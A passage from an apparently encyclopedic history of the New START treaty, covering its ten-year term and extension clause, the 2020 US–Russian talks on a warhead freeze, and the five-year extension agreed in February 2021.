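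New START replaced SORT on 5 February 2011, nearly 23 months before the limit fell due, so neither country was ever legally bound by the figure of 2,200 warheads. The parties then had seven years to reach the new treaty's lower ceiling of 1,550. From the expiry of START I in December 2009 until February 2018, the United States and Russia continuously had a strategic arms treaty in force but no legal ceiling on the number of warheads they could deploy.

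## New START (2010): ten years and one extension of up to five

New START's duration clause is a revised version of START I's. The negotiators cut the term from fifteen years to ten and let the parties choose the length of an extension, up to five years. They also dropped the provision for successive extensions and the requirement to meet about extension at least a year before the treaty expired.

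### The terms of Article XIV

Paragraph 2 of the article (U.S. Department of State text) keeps the treaty in force for ten years after the two parties exchange instruments of ratification. They did so on 5 February 2011, so the term ran to 5 February 2021. As in START I, a later agreement on strategic offensive arms would end the treaty early, even during an extension.

If either party raises the issue of extension, the parties "shall jointly consider the matter". A government that refused to discuss extension would therefore break the treaty, but one that discussed it and declined, or discussed it for years, would not.

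The parties may agree to extend New START "for a period of no more than five years". START I allowed only a five-year extension, and Woolf thought that anything shorter would have counted as an amendment. Under the new wording, the two governments could settle on six months or three years by a simple decision. The change seems to fix the defect that had made START I's option useless as a stopgap in 2009.

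Paragraph 3 allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. Those events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, which on a strict reading excludes a trade dispute or a regional war, but the withdrawing government decides whether they qualify. Because this right continues during an extension, the difference between a one-year and a five-year extension was less legal than political.

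Paragraph 4 is the clause that ended SORT. Without it, the two treaties would have run side by side until the end of 2012.

### What the article does not provide

Article XIV had no provision for automatic renewal, so the treaty would lapse unless both governments agreed to extend it. The government that valued the limits less could therefore let them expire by doing nothing.

Article XIV sets no date for deciding on an extension. In principle the parties could have agreed on the treaty's last day, but Russian law required more time. American and Russian lawyers had discussed the procedure in November 2008, when START I's extension was still undecided. According to a leaked cable from the US Mission Geneva (2008), the United States could extend without the Senate's consent, but the Russian government would need the Duma, the lower house of parliament, to pass a ratification law before an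 extension could take effect. Both governments therefore knew about the Russian step before they drafted Article XIV. In November 2019 Vladimir Leontyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, said that Moscow would need "at least six months", the Arms Control Association reported. That implied a decision by early August 2020, although parliament ultimately acted much faster.

The parties also could not change the treaty's limits by extending it. A new ceiling would have required an amendment ratified by both countries. Article XV allowed a faster route through the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed how the treaty was working, but only for changes to the Protocol that did not affect substantive rights and obligations. Article V let either side raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the same commission, but the other side did not have to agree that the weapon was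 covered by the treaty.

This mattered because Russia was developing several new weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials accepted that two of them would count under the treaty: a ten-warhead land-based missile and Avangard, a glide vehicle carried by a long-range missile. They argued that some others did not meet the treaty's definitions of a missile launcher or a heavy bomber. Because an extension could not change the treaty's terms, some Americans who wanted these weapons limited proposed extending it only if Russia first agreed to count them, and others only if Russia promised to use the extra years to negotiate a broader treaty.

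The governments could still have agreed on lower numbers outside the treaty. In 2013 Obama proposed cutting strategic weapons by about a third. Carnegie Endowment's *A New Russian US Nuclear Treaty or an Extension of New START* (2016) describes this as a proposal for a new treaty, which might have set limits of 1,000 warheads and 500 deployed missiles and bombers. Sokov's *New START Expires in 3 Years and Nobody Knows What Comes Next* (2018) describes it as a cut within New START's framework that an executive agreement could have put into effect without another ratification fight. Russia refused to consider the proposal because it left out missile defence and long-range conventional weapons, so the use of an executive agreement was never tested.

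Finally, to keep the limits legally binding beyond the five extra years, the parties would have needed a new treaty or a ratified amendment.

### One extension or several?

If the parties had extended the treaty by one year in 2021, they might not have been able to add another four in 2022.

The usual reading is that the parties could extend the treaty only once. Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* describes the clause as permitting a "one-time, five-year extension", and the clause's use of the singular "a period" gives this reading some support. START I provides better evidence. It allowed extensions for "successive five-year periods", so the negotiators adapting it in 2009 had wording for repeated extensions available and did not use it.

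The argument for the looser reading is that Article XIV does not contain the word "once" or limit how often a party may raise extension. If the cap was meant to fix the latest possible end of the treaty at February 2026, a one-year extension followed by a four-year one would have respected it. The Research Service's paraphrase, "no more than five additional years", fits both readings. The text could even mean that the parties may extend the treaty any number of times, by up to five years each time, but then the cap would have almost no effect.

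Russian officials came closest to having to say whether the treaty could be extended more than once. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said in 2019 that Moscow would accept an extension of less than five years, and in October 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed extending the treaty "at least for one year", The Moscow Times reported. But accepting a short extension does not amount to claiming a right to a second one.

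If both governments had wanted to read the clause as allowing more than one extension within the five years, they could probably have done so, because under the Vienna Convention a later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it. The Senate was the more likely obstacle, since members could have objected that they had approved only one extension. The question never arose, because the parties used all five years at once in 2021. Until then, uncertainty about the clause was a reason to be wary of a short extension, since a government that extended for one year risked losing the other four.

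### How the negotiators reached ten years

According to leaked American cables, the American delegation gave the Russians an informal paper in May 2009, in the first weeks of the talks. The paper, the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Non-Paper on Elements of a START Follow-On Treaty* (2009), proposed a duration of 5 to 10 years, with the cuts complete three to five years after entry into force. It also proposed that the two sides commit to start negotiating a second treaty promptly, with deeper cuts that would extend to shorter-range and stored warheads. Washington evidently saw the new treaty as a first stage, which helps explain why it wanted a shorter term than START I's fifteen years.

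In their reply of 1 June, in US Mission Geneva's *START Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-I)* (2009), the Russians listed duration among the topics to discuss once the two sides had agreed on what the treaty would limit, but did not name a figure. They thought that ending SORT when the new treaty took effect was "quite logical".

Less than two weeks later, the U.S. State Department sent its embassy the *U.S.-Proposed Text of a Joint Understanding Regarding a START Follow-On Treaty* (2009), a draft statement for the two presidents to sign. The draft replaced the range with a single figure of ten years and lengthened the time for reductions to seven. Russia at first wanted a vague statement and, according to Semenov, held to this until three days before the Moscow summit, when Dmitry Medvedev sent his diplomats new instructions.

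On 6 July, Obama and Medvedev agreed in *Joint Understanding by President Barack H. Obama and President Dmitry A. Medvedev* (2009) that the limits would apply seven years after entry into force. The duration item in The White House's *The Joint Understanding for The Start Follow On Treaty* (2009) repeats the American draft almost word for word. The main difference is that only a later treaty on "strategic offensive arms", rather than on "strategic nuclear forces", could supersede the new one. The broader term suited Russia, which wanted the treaty to cover missiles regardless of warhead type. The item also omits the American draft's commitment to prompt further negotiations. The nearest equivalent in the treaty itself is a passage in the preamble about giving new impetus to step-by-step reductions, which sets no date.

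None of these papers gives a reason for choosing ten years or mentions an extension. Ten years was the longest term in the original American range, and with seven years allowed for the reductions, a much shorter term would have repeated SORT's design. The extension clause must have come out of the talks between July 2009 and April 2010, and its five years match the extension periods in START I.

When the treaty went to the Senate in 2010, Republican critics mostly judged it against START I. Semenov sums up their complaint as "New START is deficient because it is not START".

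### Three years or eight

Article II requires each side to meet the central limits "seven years after entry into force of this Treaty and thereafter", which meant from 5 February 2018. New START had no interim ceilings.

Without an extension, the limits would have been binding for 10 − 7 = 3 years, from February 2018 to February 2021. With the full extension, they were binding for 10 + 5 − 7 = 8 years, to February 2026. Extending the treaty's term by half therefore made the binding period more than two and a half times as long. That period equaled START I's, whose final ceilings had applied for eight years without any extension.

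| Text | Term | Time for reductions | Binding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| American paper, May 2009 | 5 to 10 years | 3 to 5 years | 0 to 7 years |
| American draft, June 2009 | 10 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Joint Understanding, July 2009 | 10 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| New START, April 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 7 years | 3 to 8 years |

The American paper of May 2009 could have led to a treaty much like SORT, with five years for the cuts and a five-year term, or to one whose limits applied for seven years without an extension. The presidents instead agreed on a ten-year term with seven years for the cuts, so most of the time the limits could apply depended on whether their successors extended the treaty.

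Neither country needed the full seven years to reduce its warheads. Sokov wrote that both had been close to 1,550 for years. In September 2017, five months before the deadline, the United States declared 1,393 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,561, which was only 11 over the limit. Reducing launchers took longer. The U.S. Navy was cutting the launch tubes on each of its missile submarines from 24 to 20, and a submarine's warheads were not counted while it was in the shipyard.

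### The unused option, 2016 to 2019

The Obama administration briefly considered seeking an extension before it left office but did not raise it with Russia, according to the Research Service. The Carnegie Endowment article, published in August 2016, mentions an American proposal to add five years in case no new treaty was ready by 2021, probably referring to the same internal discussion. An extension agreed in 2016 would have taken effect more than four years later, but Article XIV did not forbid deciding so early.

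According to press reports, Putin suggested extending New START in his first telephone call with Donald Trump after Trump took office, and Trump rejected the idea. The call took place on 28 January 2017, although the Research Service dates it to February, when the reports came out. Sokov also wrote a year later that Moscow had proposed an extension and was still waiting for a reply.

The final limits took effect in February 2018 amid a new dispute. On 2 February the Trump administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. The review confirmed that the United States would observe the treaty until 2021 but did not indicate whether it would seek an extension, as Moniz and Nunn pointed out in *Statement from NTI CEO and Co-Chair Ernest J. Moniz*. On 5 February Russia's foreign ministry questioned how the United States had converted some of its submarine launch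 tubes and B-52 bombers.

Under New START, a launcher or bomber counts until its owner has converted or eliminated it by the procedures in the Protocol, so any American tubes and bombers whose conversion did not meet that standard still counted. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers the previous September, so it would be over the limit by Russia's count if Russia rejected even one conversion. Sokov thought the two sides could settle the dispute fairly easily because it was technical, but he doubted that either much wanted to compromise. He urged them to extend the treaty before another quarrel made an extension harder.

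He also thought they had no realistic alternative. Any new treaty would have to wait for the Pentagon to turn its policy review into detailed plans, perhaps until early 2019, and the two years left after that were too few to negotiate and ratify one. The United States also accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which made talks on a new treaty close to impossible. The two countries were also replacing their weapons at different times. Russia had nearly finished and wanted limits that would accommodate its new missiles, while the United States was only beginning and might have welcomed lower ceilings that saved money. If he is right, one side will often have little reason to accept new limits when a treaty expires, whatever term the drafters choose.

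Russia then made settling the conversion dispute a condition of extension. At the Helsinki summit in July 2018, Putin reportedly handed Trump a paper that offered an extension once the two sides had settled their disputes over implementing the treaty. Anatoly Antonov, by then ambassador in Washington, said in March 2019 that Russia would not discuss an extension until the United States had dealt with Russia's complaint. He added that Russia did not want to widen New START to cover new kinds of weapon, and that any new treaty that did so would also have to address missile defence and conventional strategic weapons.

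The Trump administration was not ready to discuss an extension either. In May 2019 two officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a review was continuing and declined to say what would happen if the treaty lapsed. They wanted a wider agreement that included China, but could not explain why China would join when it had around 300 warheads and the United States and Russia had several thousand each.

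The approaching deadline produced a Russian concession, as Americans who favoured waiting had predicted. Ryabkov said in late November 2019 that Russia had proposed the full five years, and that a shorter extension "would probably not be an optimal signal" but was still acceptable. On 5 December, according to Russia in Global Affairs, Putin offered to extend the treaty without "more conditions or discussion". But Russia had only dropped its own complaint. It had not changed its position on new weapons and could not bring China into the talks.

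By then Russia had repeatedly raised extension for almost three years. The American review had lasted too long to count as "joint" consideration in any real sense, but Article XIV does not specify when delay becomes a breach. START I's rule would have required the parties to meet by 5 February 2020, though a meeting might have changed little, since the one in November 2008 decided nothing. In April 2020, ten months before the treaty was due to expire, the Trump administration had still not decided whether to propose or accept an extension.

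## The 2020 talks: a warhead freeze, China and a one-year offer

On 10 April 2020 the State Department appointed Marshall Billingslea as special presidential envoy for arms control. He came from the Treasury, where he had worked on financial pressure against foreign governments, and had earlier advised Jesse Helms, the senator who helped make SORT a treaty but opposed most arms control. The department announced that President Trump wanted arms control "that moves beyond the bilateral treaties of the past", as Reif and Bugos reported in *Trump Appoints Special Arms Control Envoy* (2020). By late October Washington had dropped most of its opening demands and Moscow had offered to freeze its whole stock of warheads for a year, but the two governments still had not agreed to extend New START when Trump left office.

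Kingston Reif and Shannon Bugos covered the talks for the Arms Control Association and publicly argued for an extension, which influenced their reporting. Billingslea gave his reasons in speeches and interviews.

### The American case

Billingslea made his first speech as envoy on 21 May at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said any extension had to come with progress towards a new agreement that covered all nuclear weapons, included China and had stronger verification. *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Morrison, 2020) contains the transcript.

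China's arsenal was still small. Outside estimates put it at about 300 warheads and the Pentagon's estimate was lower, while the United States and Russia had about 6,000 each, including retired ones. But in 2019 the head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had forecast that China would at least double its stockpile, and said it had launched more ballistic missiles the previous year than the rest of the world combined. Billingslea argued that it made no sense to wait until China had caught up before limiting it, because a limit should prevent the build-up. If Russia and China started arming against each other, the United States might have to respond to both, and a treaty between Washington and Moscow would not prevent that.

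He complained that New START left out much of Russia's arsenal. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, cited a Pentagon estimate that Russia had up to 2,000 short-range warheads, none of which the treaty limited, and was adding more. The Senate had raised the same problem when it approved New START in 2010, and had asked for a further agreement on these short-range weapons. Russia was also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, and did not accept that the treaty covered either. Billingslea told senators in July that such weapons should not exist.

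In a television interview, *U.S., Russia close to a deal on nuclear arms control*, he told Schifrin that New START constrained 90 to 92 per cent of the American arsenal but 45 per cent or less of the Russian one. He must have been counting nearly every warhead built for a long-range missile or bomber, including those in storage, which the treaty did not limit. Topychkanov's *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* gives the treaty's own count in September 2020 as 1,457 American and 1,447 Russian warheads, about a quarter of each side's estimated total. The imbalance in short-range weapons was real, but New START left most warheads on both sides unlimited.

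Billingslea objected that Russia did not have to share telemetry from its new missiles and that inspectors arrived too slowly and too seldom. He put more weight on Russia's record of compliance. The United States had left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of secretly building a missile the treaty banned. He also accused Russia of breaking the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, in which the two countries made parallel political commitments, without inspections, to withdraw and destroy many of their short-range weapons. If he was right about the initiatives, Russia had already broken an unverified promise about these same weapons.

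American officers had a higher opinion of New START than Billingslea did. Vice Admiral David Kriete, the deputy commander of the forces that operate American nuclear weapons, had said in 2019 that the treaty's inspections gave "great insight" into Russian capabilities. Washington had also certified that Russia was complying. But these judgments concern the weapons New START covered, and Billingslea's strongest points were about weapons outside the treaty.

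This made the extension a valuable bargaining chip. Billingslea believed that Russia badly wanted it, and that Washington would lose its leverage for a wider deal if it extended the treaty for nothing. Russia had also asked for limits on American missile defences, the inclusion of France and Britain in the talks, and the removal of American nuclear weapons from Europe. Billingslea ruled these out, which left the administration with little else to offer.

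### Empty chairs in Vienna

On 8 June Billingslea invited China to talks in Vienna, and China declined the next day. When he met Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, on 22 June, the Americans had put Chinese flags in front of empty seats, and Billingslea posted a photograph of them online. A Chinese spokesman called this unserious and pointed out that the flags had the wrong design (Reif and Bugos, *No Progress Toward Extending New START*, 2020).

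China refused mainly because it had far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia. Fu Cong, who headed arms control at its foreign ministry, said in July that it was unrealistic to expect China to join talks on reductions with two countries that had thousands. He said China would take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. He also suspected that Washington wanted a pretext for letting New START lapse. He offered instead to discuss stability and the risk of nuclear war among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, in talks that would not have set limits on weapons.

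The difference in arsenal sizes made the American demand hard to turn into a treaty. A common ceiling of 1,550 warheads would have let China expand its arsenal to about five times its size. A lower ceiling for China alone would have required it to formally accept permanent inferiority. Inspections would also have been riskier for China, since a country with few weapons depends more on keeping their locations secret.

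The Trump administration never said which of these it had in mind. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, complained in late July that it should at least put in writing what it wanted from China. When Morrison asked what the United States had that China wanted, Billingslea replied that he was more interested in what China needed to do. He argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliged China to negotiate, and that talks with Washington and Moscow would give it great-power status. China's leaders evidently did not think that status was worth accepting a limit on their arsenal.

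Russia would not press China to attend. Ryabkov called the decision China's "sovereign right", and Russian officials repeated that if China joined, France and Britain should too. Russia held to its 2019 offer of a five-year extension without conditions, leaving other weapons to separate talks. It argued that the treaty had worked and that too little time remained to replace it.

There was also a legal reason to keep conditions out: additions to New START, unlike a plain extension, would have needed ratification by both countries. Ryabkov said in August that such additions were impossible "both for political and procedural reasons". The existing limits were no great burden to Russia, which in September had 510 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 700.

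Russia wanted to discuss American missile defences, weapons in space and long-range conventional weapons. With those excluded from the talks, the Trump administration was asking Russia to limit the weapons in which it had an advantage, in return for an extension that Russian officials said both countries needed equally. Lavrov said in July that if Washington declined to extend the treaty, "we will not insist".

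### From a treaty with China to a freeze with Russia

Experts from both sides met in Vienna at the end of July, and Billingslea and Ryabkov returned there on 17 and 18 August. By then the administration had stopped insisting that China take part at once. *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that it instead wanted a politically binding framework with Russia that would cover all warheads, tighten New START's verification and be able to include China later. If Russia signed, Washington would consider extending New START for less than five years.

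Ryabkov answered that Russia would not extend the treaty "at any cost". On 21 September, Billingslea told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that without a framework the United States would let New START lapse and increase its deployed forces immediately afterwards. He also warned that Washington would add further conditions if Russia did not agree before the American election on 3 November. Ryabkov replied that there were "no grounds for any kind of deal" on those terms (Reif and Bugos, *U.S., Russia Hit Impasse on New START*, 2020).

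The threat was partly credible. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, had found in August that returning to SORT's level would cost the Pentagon no more than its existing plans, though a larger build-up with new missiles and bombers could cost more than $400 billion. But in July the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had published a report, available to the Russians, saying that the Pentagon was assuming New START would be extended and had no plans to change its forces.

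In October the administration changed its offer again. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, met Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, in Geneva on 2 October. Billingslea met Ryabkov in Helsinki on 5 October, the day Lavrov said that New START "is going to die". The Americans dropped the detailed framework for a successor and now proposed a short extension of the treaty and, for the same period, a freeze on each side's total number of warheads.

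On 13 October Billingslea claimed there was "an agreement in principle at the highest levels of our two governments", which had yet to reach his Russian counterpart. The Russian foreign ministry called this a delusion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal*. Ryabkov said a freeze was unacceptable unless the two sides also dealt with missile defence, space and conventional weapons. He added that if American officials wanted to announce an agreement before the election, they would not get one.

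### The offers of 16 and 20 October

At a televised meeting of his Security Council on 16 October, Vladimir Putin proposed extending New START "unconditionally for at least a year" to allow substantive talks, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's new initiatives on nuclear missile arms control* (2020). He did not mention a freeze. O'Brien called the proposal a "non-starter" the same day and said that Patrushev had seemed ready in Geneva to accept an extension and a freeze together.

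Four days later Russia accepted a freeze. The foreign ministry offered to extend the treaty for one year and to make a political commitment to freeze "the number of nuclear warheads that each side possesses" during that year, provided the United States added no further demands to the freeze. The two sides could use the time for talks on everything that affected strategic stability, which for Moscow included missile defence. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election*, could not establish whether Patrushev had already agreed to this in Geneva or Moscow changed its mind between 16 and 20 October.

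The State Department answered within hours that it was ready to meet immediately "to finalize a verifiable agreement", according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The difficulty was the word "verifiable". Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna, welcomed the reply but thought the word needed clarifying, according to Meduza's *Kremlin suddenly offers arms control treaty extension with the major warhead freeze* (2020). Billingslea said on television that evening that the two sides were "very, very close", and that verification was a basic part of an arms control deal, not an addition to one.

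The table lists the main offers of 2020. The verification details of the October offer are less certain than the rest because they come from an unnamed American official who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

| Offer | Length of extension | Conditions | Weapons covered | Verification | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, until mid-October | Five years | None | Those under New START | New START's | Treaty extension |
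| United States, August | Short, length not stated | Russia signs a framework that China can join later | All warheads | Tighter New START rules and new measures for other warheads | Treaty extension and a political commitment |
| United States, October | One year | A freeze for the same year | New START's, and all warheads under the freeze | New START's, declared totals, and monitors at warhead plants in time | Treaty extension and a political commitment |
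| Russia, 16 October | At least one year | None | Those under New START | New START's | Treaty extension |
| Russia, 20 October | One year | No further American demands on the freeze | New START's, and all warheads under the freeze | New START's, nothing for the freeze | Treaty extension and a political commitment |

By 20 October the two governments had agreed on the length, the weapons and the legal form, and disagreed only about how to verify the freeze. Ryabkov told the Russian news agency Interfax on 22 October that the Americans seemed to want "verification for the verification's sake". He counted the one-year term and the freeze as two Russian concessions and asked Washington to drop its monitoring demand in return. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020), he and O'Brien each acknowledged that day that the Americans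 wanted to settle verification before extending the treaty, while the Russians wanted to discuss it afterwards.

### What a freeze on all warheads would have needed

A freeze would have covered the stored and short-range warheads that New START left out, as well as the deployed ones it limited. It would not have replaced New START, because a government could still have moved warheads from storage to missiles without changing its total. In August, Billingslea had described combining the two as a "hybrid approach", in which the limits on long-range forces stayed and the overall inventory did not grow.

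In November he reduced the problem to two questions: "what is a warhead and how many will be allowed under the cap." The definition matters because both countries keep retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Suppose a country has 4,000 usable warheads and 2,000 retired ones, and during the year of the freeze it builds 100 new warheads and dismantles 100 retired ones. It now has 4,100 usable warheads but still 6,000 in total, so it has broken the freeze only if retired warheads don't count. The negotiators would have had to settle this and decide how to treat partly disassembled weapons.

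The freeze would have capped each side at a baseline, the number of warheads it declared on the first day. According to The Wall Street Journal's source, the administration wanted declared totals for warheads deployed on systems of every range and for those in storage. New START's data exchanges did not include figures for stored or short-range warheads. To check these totals, inspectors would have needed access to storage sites that no treaty had opened to them. Without that access, each government would have had to compare the other's figures with its own intelligence estimates.

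Monitoring at the plants would have checked something else. If B is the baseline, P the number of warheads a country's plants turn out during the year and D the number they dismantle, the stock at the end of the year is

B + P − D

and the country keeps to the freeze if P is no larger than D. Monitors who watched every plant's gates could in principle check this without knowing B. Billingslea had the same comparison in mind when he spoke of making sure that production did not exceed the number of warheads coming in for dismantlement. For a freeze of one year the plants therefore mattered more than the baseline. The baseline would have mattered more for the treaty the administration hoped to negotiate during that year, because governments cannot agree on reductions without agreeing on a starting point.

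Monitoring the plant gates would have been harder than it was under START I, when American monitors counted missiles leaving the plant at Votkinsk. Warheads are much smaller than missiles, and Billingslea conceded that finding them had always been one of the big challenges. He thought American weapons laboratories had workable solutions that combined technology and procedure. The monitors would also have had to distinguish new warheads from those returning to base after repair, without seeing secret design details. The United States would have had to admit Russian monitors to its own plants on the same terms.

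When Russia made its offer on 20 October, the US election was two weeks away and New START had 108 days left. New START had taken almost a year to negotiate, even though the negotiators could borrow much of its verification from START I. The pandemic had also stopped inspections in March, after each country had carried out only two of the 18 it was allowed that year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*, arms control experts argued that nobody had tried such a freeze before and that too few weeks remained to settle the details.

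The official who spoke to The Wall Street Journal seemed to accept that monitors could not arrive at once. Russia would only have needed to agree to technical talks on how to put them in place eventually. The two sides could have settled this much smaller demand in weeks, but Russia treated it as the first step back to the monitoring at Votkinsk. Lavrov said on 12 November that American inspectors had sat outside Russian military plants in the 1990s and that "there is no coming back to this system". He also objected that the Americans wanted Russia to recount its warheads and sort them into categories.

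Russia's version had its own defect, since it excluded a definition, a declaration and any exchange of data as well as monitoring. Neither side would have had an agreed number against which to accuse the other of cheating. Billingslea called this a "fake freeze" in a speech on 17 November, published as Billingslea (2020), *Arms Control and the New START Treaty*. The label was fair in that neither side could have used the freeze to prove compliance. But governments had made political commitments on arms without strict verification before, as Reif and Bugos pointed out, and this one would have lasted only a year.

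### Stalemate

The offers did not change before the election. On 27 October Ryabkov said that Russia had "met the U.S. halfway twice" and received only extra conditions in reply, according to Interfax's *Moscow, Washington not close to any agreement on New START* (2020). The next day O'Brien still hoped for a deal if the two sides could resolve the verification issues. Joe Biden, who won the election, had promised during the campaign to seek an extension without conditions.

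Stephen Biegun, the deputy secretary of state, confirmed on 9 November that the definition of a warhead and verification were still obstacles to a deal. He said that Russia was weighing whether to settle now or wait for a better offer after 20 January, and that waiting was still somewhat risky, though less so than before the election. Ryabkov saw nothing new in the American position. Lavrov, referring to the recounts and lawsuits in the United States, said that Russia would wait "until the dust settles", as Reif and Bugos report in *New START Deal to Wait for Biden* (2020). On 30 November Ryabkov again called for a five-year extension without additional conditions.

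### What holding back the extension won

Billingslea disputed the view that he had gained nothing, arguing that Putin had publicly accepted a cap on all warheads and that this was now the minimum for any future agreement. He said a simple extension that failed to use that concession would show "a profound lack of negotiating acumen".

Russia's offer of 20 October was a concession. A week earlier Ryabkov had refused to discuss a freeze separately from missile defence, space and conventional weapons. Now Russia would accept a one-year freeze and, on those three issues, asked only for talks. If American estimates were right, only Russia was adding to its short-range warheads, so a freeze would also have restrained it more than the United States. Isachenkov and Lee (2020), reporting for the Associated Press, called the offer a shift in Moscow's position.

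The one-year term also carried a risk for Russia. On the usual reading of Article XIV, the parties could extend New START only once, so with a one-year extension the treaty might have expired for good on 5 February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had asked for five years through most of 2020, but it had said in 2019 that it could accept less, so agreeing to one year was the smaller of the two concessions Ryabkov claimed.

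It is harder to judge how much Russia would have given up under the freeze. The freeze was to last a year, the United States could not have checked it, and Moscow made the offer when it could expect a better one from Biden if he won. Russia may have made the offer partly because it would look reasonable if Washington refused. The offer may still have been sincere, and the administration could have tested it by accepting.

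Withholding the extension plausibly helped to produce the offer, since Russia would have had no obvious reason to propose a freeze in October 2020 if Washington had extended New START that January. But Russia moved only after Washington had given up its demand for China's immediate participation and then the framework for a new treaty, neither of which it had won by refusing to extend.

American leverage was weak because Russia had good reason to doubt that the treaty would lapse. Biden had promised to extend it, and he might win the coming election. Billingslea warned that American terms would get harder after the election, but a Russian official who expected Biden to win could expect an extension without concessions. When Schifrin asked whether Biden's promise reduced American leverage, Billingslea said, "No, not in the least." The administration had also waited more than three years to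 begin serious talks, so its deadline fell only three months after the election. With a year or two to negotiate, it might have got further on the definition and the baseline, and Russia would have had less reason to wait.

The administration could have accepted Russia's terms in October and used the year to negotiate verification. It would then have had an unverified promise and another deadline in twelve months, but it insisted on verification first and got neither an extension nor a freeze. Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, came close to proposing such a deal on 20 October, when they urged Trump to extend New START without delay and suggested that a mutual freeze might accompany the extension.

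The minimum that Billingslea claimed to have set did not last. A senior official in the new administration said there was no sign that the two sides had ever agreed on terms. On 27 January 2021, as the two governments prepared to extend the treaty for five years, Ryabkov said that the freeze had come "in a package" with Trump's one-year extension and that there was no reason to return to it (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*).

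## The five-year extension of February 2021

Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before New START was due to expire, and his advisers had not settled how long an extension to seek. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, had said on 3 January that the new administration would have to look at the treaty "right out of the gate". Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, had warned in December that Russia would have to go through numerous steps amounting to formal ratification, and that the timetable was demanding (Reif and Bugos, *No Deal Yet as New START Expiration Nears*, 2021). The two governments nevertheless completed the extension in fourteen days, two days before the treaty was due to expire.

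### From the inauguration to the exchange of notes

Antony Blinken, Biden's nominee for secretary of state, told senators at his confirmation hearing on 19 January that he expected to seek an extension and would come to them "almost immediately" to discuss it, The Moscow Times reported. On inauguration day the Russian foreign ministry signalled that it was ready to extend the treaty, according to *Russia obtains an extension to the START-3 treaty* (2021), an analysis by OSW, a research institute in Warsaw.

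On 21 January The Washington Post reported that Biden would seek the full five years, and Jen Psaki, the White House press secretary, confirmed it later that day. She said an extension made even more sense when relations with Russia were adversarial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden seeks five-year extension of New START treaty with Kremlin*. The administration attached no conditions. Russia had been asking for this for most of 2020, so the announcement settled the only substantive question. Over the next few days a Russian delegation held talks at the State Department, and Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, spoke to Sullivan by phone.

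The two sides agreed to the extension in Moscow on 26 January by exchanging diplomatic notes, which are reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021). The American embassy proposed extending the treaty until 5 February 2026, and the Russian foreign ministry accepted the same day. Apart from diplomatic courtesies, the rest of the text covered how the agreement would take effect. Each government would send a second note once it had completed its internal procedures, and the extension would enter into force on the date of the later note. Russia's parliament could therefore vote on terms the two governments had already fixed.

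Biden and Vladimir Putin held their first telephone call as presidents that day. The White House's *Readout of President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2021) says they discussed their willingness to extend the treaty and agreed that their teams would work urgently to finish by 5 February. TASS's *Putin, Biden express satisfaction over agreement to extend New START* reports the Kremlin's account, that the presidents welcomed the notes already exchanged. The two accounts are compatible because the notes had settled the terms and only the procedures remained. Biden also raised Russia's hacking of American networks, its interference in the 2020 election and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader.

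Putin's bill appeared on the Duma's website that evening (*Putin Submits Bill to Extend New START by 5 Years*, The Moscow Times, 2021). The Duma approved it the next day by 399 votes to none, with no abstentions, and the upper house approved it within hours (*Putin Hails Extension of New START Treaty*, The Moscow Times, 2021). Putin signed the law on 29 January. On 3 February the Russian foreign ministry and the American embassy exchanged their second notes, and the extension entered into force the same day (*New START extended for 5 yrs on Feb 3*, Interfax, 2021).

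The day before the extension, a Russian court sentenced Navalny to more than two years in prison. Tandon (2021) reported in *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise* that Blinken had demanded his release and that Russian police had rounded up more than 10,000 of his supporters. Neither government made the extension depend on this or any other dispute. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, told PBS NewsHour in *U.S. and Russia agree to extend limits on nuclear arms* that long-range missiles threatened the existence of the United States, so Washington had to keep working on that threat whatever else divided the two countries.

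### Two legal routes to one date

Biden did not ask the Senate to vote. The Senate had approved the extension clause along with the rest of New START in 2010, in effect consenting in advance to an extension of up to five years. WAMC's *In phone call, Biden presses Putin over cyber breach, Navalny* (2021) gave the clause as the reason Biden needed no separate approval. The American note accordingly cited paragraph 2 of Article XIV as its authority. Blinken's promise to consult the senators was a courtesy, and those who disliked the decision could not block it.

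The extension did not need Senate approval, which mattered because most Republican members of Congress who commented were critical, according to Reif and Bugos. Democrats and their allies held 50 of the Senate's 100 seats in early 2021. A new treaty would have needed at least 17 Republican votes if all senators had voted. New START had won 13 in 2010.

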